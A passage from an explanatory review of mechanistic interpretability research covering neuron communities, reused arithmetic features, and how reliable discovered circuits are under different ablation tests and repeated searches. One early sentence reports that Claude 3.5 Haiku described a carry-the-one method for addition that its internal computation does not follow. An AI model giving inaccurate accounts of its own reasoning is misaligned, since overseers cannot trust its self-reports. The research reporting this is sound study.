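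Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines rough and exact information when it adds numbers. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates a sum near 92 and another that determines that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which isn't what the graph shows.

### Six neurons that can cover for one another

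The word after "an" should begin with a vowel sound. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shilov and colleagues found a community of six neurons that helps to ensure this, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal prediction. Keeping them but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

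They then tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community passed their tests. The other MLP neurons in the six layers were off throughout, except for four that are nearly always important. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
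| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14 has the largest effect by itself, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

Simply adding the neurons' effects on the log-odds could produce this pattern. Suppose there is only one right word and the model is normally certain of it. The divergence of 4.56 without any of the six neurons then means the word has a probability of about 1%, or log-odds of −4.6. Neuron 14 alone raises the probability to about 51%, which adds about 4.6 to the log-odds. Neurons 2, 8, 12 and 13 together raise it to about 52%, which also adds about 4.6.

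If these contributions add up, the five neurons bring the probability to about 99%. Neuron 5 can then raise it very little further, although it matters a great deal when some of the others are missing. This check is rough because it treats an average over 100 prompts as a single prompt. But it shows how components whose contributions add up can look like an OR gate, so that a search testing them one at a time would discard all six.

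The community that copies names from earlier in the text has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing them changed the model's prediction from "Delta" to "location". Removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 alone raised the mean divergence to 7.37, enough to cut the probability of a previously certain word to below 0.1%.

A one-at-a-time search would find this neuron immediately, but the neuron can't do the copying alone, because only attention can bring the name forward from its earlier position. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the community may work with induction heads, but they haven't tested this.

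### What most neuron communities do

Researchers often study tasks such as addition and recalling capitals, but these may not be typical of what a model does. The communities that Shilov and colleagues found in ordinary text give a broader picture. The last column shows each class's share of the prompts that the classified communities covered.

| Class | Example | Communities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
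| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a bracket | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a name split into tokens | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copying a name or adding numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Choosing "is" or "are" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
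| Other | No clear shared function | 5.3% | 2.5% |

An unexpectedly large class of neuron communities suppresses tokens. One of these communities has only two neurons, both in layer 29. After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 21%, and removing the two neurons raises it to 74%.

The classes also differ in depth. Sub-word completion is most common in the first layer, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and computation occur mostly in layers 17 to 22, grammar from layer 18 onwards, and token suppression in the last layers. Exceptions include the "an" community and a community in the first seven layers that detects the plural ending "-s". When Shilov and colleagues removed the plural community, the model continued as though the noun were singular.

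### Reuse across tasks, languages and model sizes

The addition neurons are the clearest case of reuse. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. All but one of the neurons selected for the first three tasks were also among the 28 selected for addition. Shilov and colleagues found many of the same neurons with a simple gradient score. Their 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

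A multiplication community of 42 neurons contributes to explicit products, prime factorisations and unit conversions. For "799 = 17 x", removing the community changed the model's answer from 47 to 43.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in some surprising places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic there.

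The same study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the right language each time. This worked only when the inserted activations were increased to about four times their normal strength. Part of the circuit works by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs can't show.

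There is less evidence on reuse across model sizes. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translation, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The comparison covers only which features are active, so the circuits that use them may still differ. Nikankin and colleagues report similar arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which suggests that the general approach isn't specific to one model or size. The evidence for the periodic addition mechanism is narrower, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume that it exists in the same form outside Llama 3.1 8B.

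## Whether a discovered circuit is the model's mechanism

When a circuit scores well with everything else ablated, researchers usually conclude that it shows how the model does the task. This assumes that the circuit also scores well under other reasonable tests, and on individual prompts as well as on average. It also assumes that no very different circuit does equally well, or at least that the differences don't matter, and that the researchers have correctly understood what the parts do. Each assumption has failed in some of the cases researchers have checked.

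### The score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They described the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole components, using average activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the test with other reasonable choices:

- Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially. When the test also respected the circuit's token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.
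- Activations from other prompts gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only when ablating components.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions given in the circuit, lowered the score.
- Computing the average activations from more sentences raised it.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging first gives means of 2.05 and 1.65, for a score of 80%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, for a mean of 188%. Scoring each prompt first also gave much higher results on the IOI circuit.

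Some of these disagreements are about what the task includes. In an example from the same study, a compiled Tracr model computes the fraction of "x" tokens, and one edge gives the attention head the position of each token. Patching this edge from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same on every prompt, so the circuit can omit it. Setting the edge to zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the circuit must include it.

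The ACDC paper treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, even though its search methods patched in activations from other prompts, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When the reference circuit used the same ablation as the search, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Even a model compiled from a known program has no single correct circuit until researchers choose an ablation method. For IOI, a circuit that passes under zero ablation must also compute that a name comes next, whereas average activations supply that information. Researchers can resolve this kind of disagreement by stating which information the circuit is given, but that doesn't help with choices unrelated to the task, such as the number of sentences in the average.

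### Overlap with another circuit

Researchers sometimes judge a new circuit by how much it overlaps with a known one. This can mislead because one missing edge can matter more than hundreds of shared ones, as EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement showed.

For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. Circuits that shared more components were generally more faithful on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86, but a moderate overlap was a poor predictor of that faithfulness.

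The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it worked on more tasks.

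### Good averages and bad prompts

A circuit's errors can cancel out, so that it matches the model on average. On the IOI circuit, the middle half of the individual faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence on all one million pairs.

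| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst IOI prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these words activate components outside the circuit. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the clean prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit did better, making the same top prediction as the model even on its ten worst pairs.

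The averages are also poor. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of only 0.6%. The divergences are large partly because the replacement prompts could differ from the clean ones in the place and the object as well as the names, whereas the original dataset changed only the names. The concentration of failures on particular words is therefore more informative than the size of the divergences.

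### Several perfect explanations of one network

Proving that a circuit is unique requires ruling out every alternative. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, giving it 18 connections and about 262,000 possible subsets of them.

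Many circuits in this network computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. To see how this can happen, suppose the inputs are a and b, and two neurons compute 2a + b and a + 2b.

| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

XOR means "at least one, but not both". Two explanations of the neurons' roles fit all four inputs. In one, the first neuron detects "at least one", because its value is then 1 or more, and the second detects "both", because its value is then 3. The other explanation swaps the two roles.

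Interventions can rule out some interpretations, but here they left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms predicted the changes perfectly, each in several places in the network.

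A language model processes a much wider range of inputs than a toy network, which might rule out more explanations, but it also has far more possible circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the number of valid explanations in their toy networks grew dramatically with network size.

### Noise in the scores

Chance also affects which circuit a search returns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that the same edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt.

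Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the estimated average could easily be 0.05 or 0.15. If the search keeps edges with estimated averages above 0.08, whether it keeps this one depends on which prompts were used.

The three researchers then tested EAP and several variants on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They used bootstrapping, which meant drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searching again on each. They also paraphrased prompts and changed the search settings. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. The researchers recommend routinely bootstrapping circuits and reporting how much they vary.

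Variation between prompts can reflect real differences in mechanism rather than noise, since a head may matter for one sentence template and not for another. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which IOI circuits traced on single prompts fell into families that depended on the template. Averaging over all the prompts would then mix several mechanisms.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

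Unstable circuits matter less if they all do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they do, using a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target.

The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training text. Four groups of prompts used words from different frequency bands, matched for length, and a control group mixed the bands. The researchers generated three datasets for each group and ran ACDC on every dataset in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

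These were good circuits by the usual standards. Each circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. The table shows overlap in edges instead of components.

| Model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Accuracy on own group | Accuracy on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
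| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different groups overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same group, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger. But repeated runs on the same group differed almost as much as runs on different groups, and the circuits worked nearly as well on other groups as on their own. Someone who ran ACDC only once on rare words and once on common ones could easily miss this and conclude that the model copies them in different ways.

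The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges of the smaller ones.

They think the small remaining advantage on a circuit's own group is a side effect of patching from other prompts, because it disappeared under zero ablation. That evidence is weak for the three largest models, which could hardly do the task under zero ablation.

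### What the circuits share

The edges that appeared in the circuits for all five groups form a strict core. Alone, it kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. A looser core, made of edges found for at least three of the five groups, did much better, closing at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Many of the heads in the strict core were previous-token heads and induction heads, which together perform a well-known form of copying.

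Another result is harder to interpret. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one group to the strict core, accuracy on the other groups rose 81–97% as much as on that group. They define specific edges as those found for only one group, and elsewhere they say that such edges add almost nothing. Yet in all five models, the reported gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The test may therefore have restored every edge outside the core, including many that several groups share. This problem doesn't affect the accuracies in the table, which come from whole circuits.

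An experiment that doesn't depend on ACDC supports the main conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

Word frequency does affect how early the model's prediction settles. When the researchers read off the prediction after each layer, it settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common ones. Two prompts can therefore use interchangeable circuits even though their predictions settle at different layers.

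### Testing edges or testing their sources

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most studies would have missed this pattern because they don't test the exact edges the search selected. If ACDC keeps one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, an edge-level test ablates the other 99, but a source-level test leaves them in place.

The two tests can give very different results. In Pythia-1.4b, the strict core had an accuracy of 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, higher than the 88% for the complete ACDC circuits. In Pythia-70m, the strict core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the source-level test. The increase should be smaller for a complete circuit, because the strict core is missing many of the edges it needs.

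Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting the edge-level score and treating the source-level score as an upper limit. A source-level test is still reasonable if a researcher claims only that certain components matter. It can't support a claim about how they connect.

### Whether the tests would detect a real difference

A method that never finds different mechanisms would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt signals which rule applies. The model has to copy a word from the prompt under one rule, and ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training under the other.

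Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged the memorised answers. The two rules therefore relied on different parts of those six models.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

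This shows the method can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but it might still miss two that use the same heads in different ways. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two circuits could look interchangeable even if they used an edge at different positions.

The researchers found a similar pattern with 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for circuits on their own frequency band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points. Rarer words did not consistently give larger circuits on this task.

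They also repeated the copying study with EAP-IG and again found no consistent advantage. However, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits were only 2–15% accurate in the four larger models. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. It does much better on the MIB benchmark, where large circuits count for most of the score.

### Hypothesis tests, guarantees and their cost

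A hypothesis test measures how likely a result would be if the circuit were no good. The simplest version compares the circuit with random ones. Each of the 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. A circuit no better than random would have a 1 in 101 chance of outperforming all 100. But this test is easy to pass, because a few randomly chosen edges rarely form a working path from input to output.

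Shi and colleagues developed more formal tests of faithfulness in 2024. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. In their statistical study, Méloux and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as fixed. Passing them therefore doesn't show that another search would find a similar circuit.

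Exhaustive checks are infeasible for language models. Méloux and colleagues, citing Adolfi and colleagues, write that listing all possible circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. Even causal scrubbing, a very strict test of a single circuit, can require too much computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP block or skip it, so the model's 12 layers give (13 × 2)¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths.

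Sampling can still give a mathematical guarantee about how often a circuit fails badly. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved such a guarantee for the divergence between a circuit and the full model. If one measures the divergence on 1,049 independently drawn cases and takes the 99.5th percentile of the results, then with 95% probability, at most 1% of all cases have a divergence larger than that value.

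The guarantee doesn't limit how bad that last 1% can be, and it covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. Their IOI dataset has only eight possible objects, for example, so the guarantee doesn't cover prompts with a ninth. It also doesn't establish whether a different circuit would do as well.

### When several circuits pass

Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, but the usual scores can't guarantee this. In the earlier toy case, where either A or B suffices, the completeness score showed that a circuit containing only A was incomplete. Suppose the output also requires a third component, C. The circuit of A and C works alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing it also removes C, so its completeness is 0, which is ideal. The circuit of B and C gets the same perfect scores.

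Something similar may have happened with the copying circuits, which differed in many edges even though removing any one circuit destroyed the model's performance. It could also happen with the redundant neurons of the "an" community if a search kept only some of them. Wang and colleagues' stricter completeness test would detect the missing component, because removing A breaks the first circuit but not the model.

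Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC samples from a class of equivalent circuits. One can treat this class as the explanation. In the toy case, "C and either A or B" describes the model better than either circuit does, and it correctly predicts that the model still works without A. But their results don't establish that the model has several independent routes. The circuits could also differ because the search is unstable, or because there are many ways to choose a small circuit that works.

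Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. In their study of toy networks, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Several explanations can meet that standard. But circuits that agree on one set of prompts may disagree on another, as Drori's pruned pronoun circuits showed. Testing each circuit on new kinds of prompts can expose such differences.

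To find the stable part of a circuit, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times, or five times for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes much of the noise, but it can also remove essential edges. If the model needs any one of five interchangeable edges and each run keeps a different one, a majority vote discards all five. Researchers therefore have to test the combined circuit again, edge by edge, before treating it as more reliable than the circuits from the individual runs.
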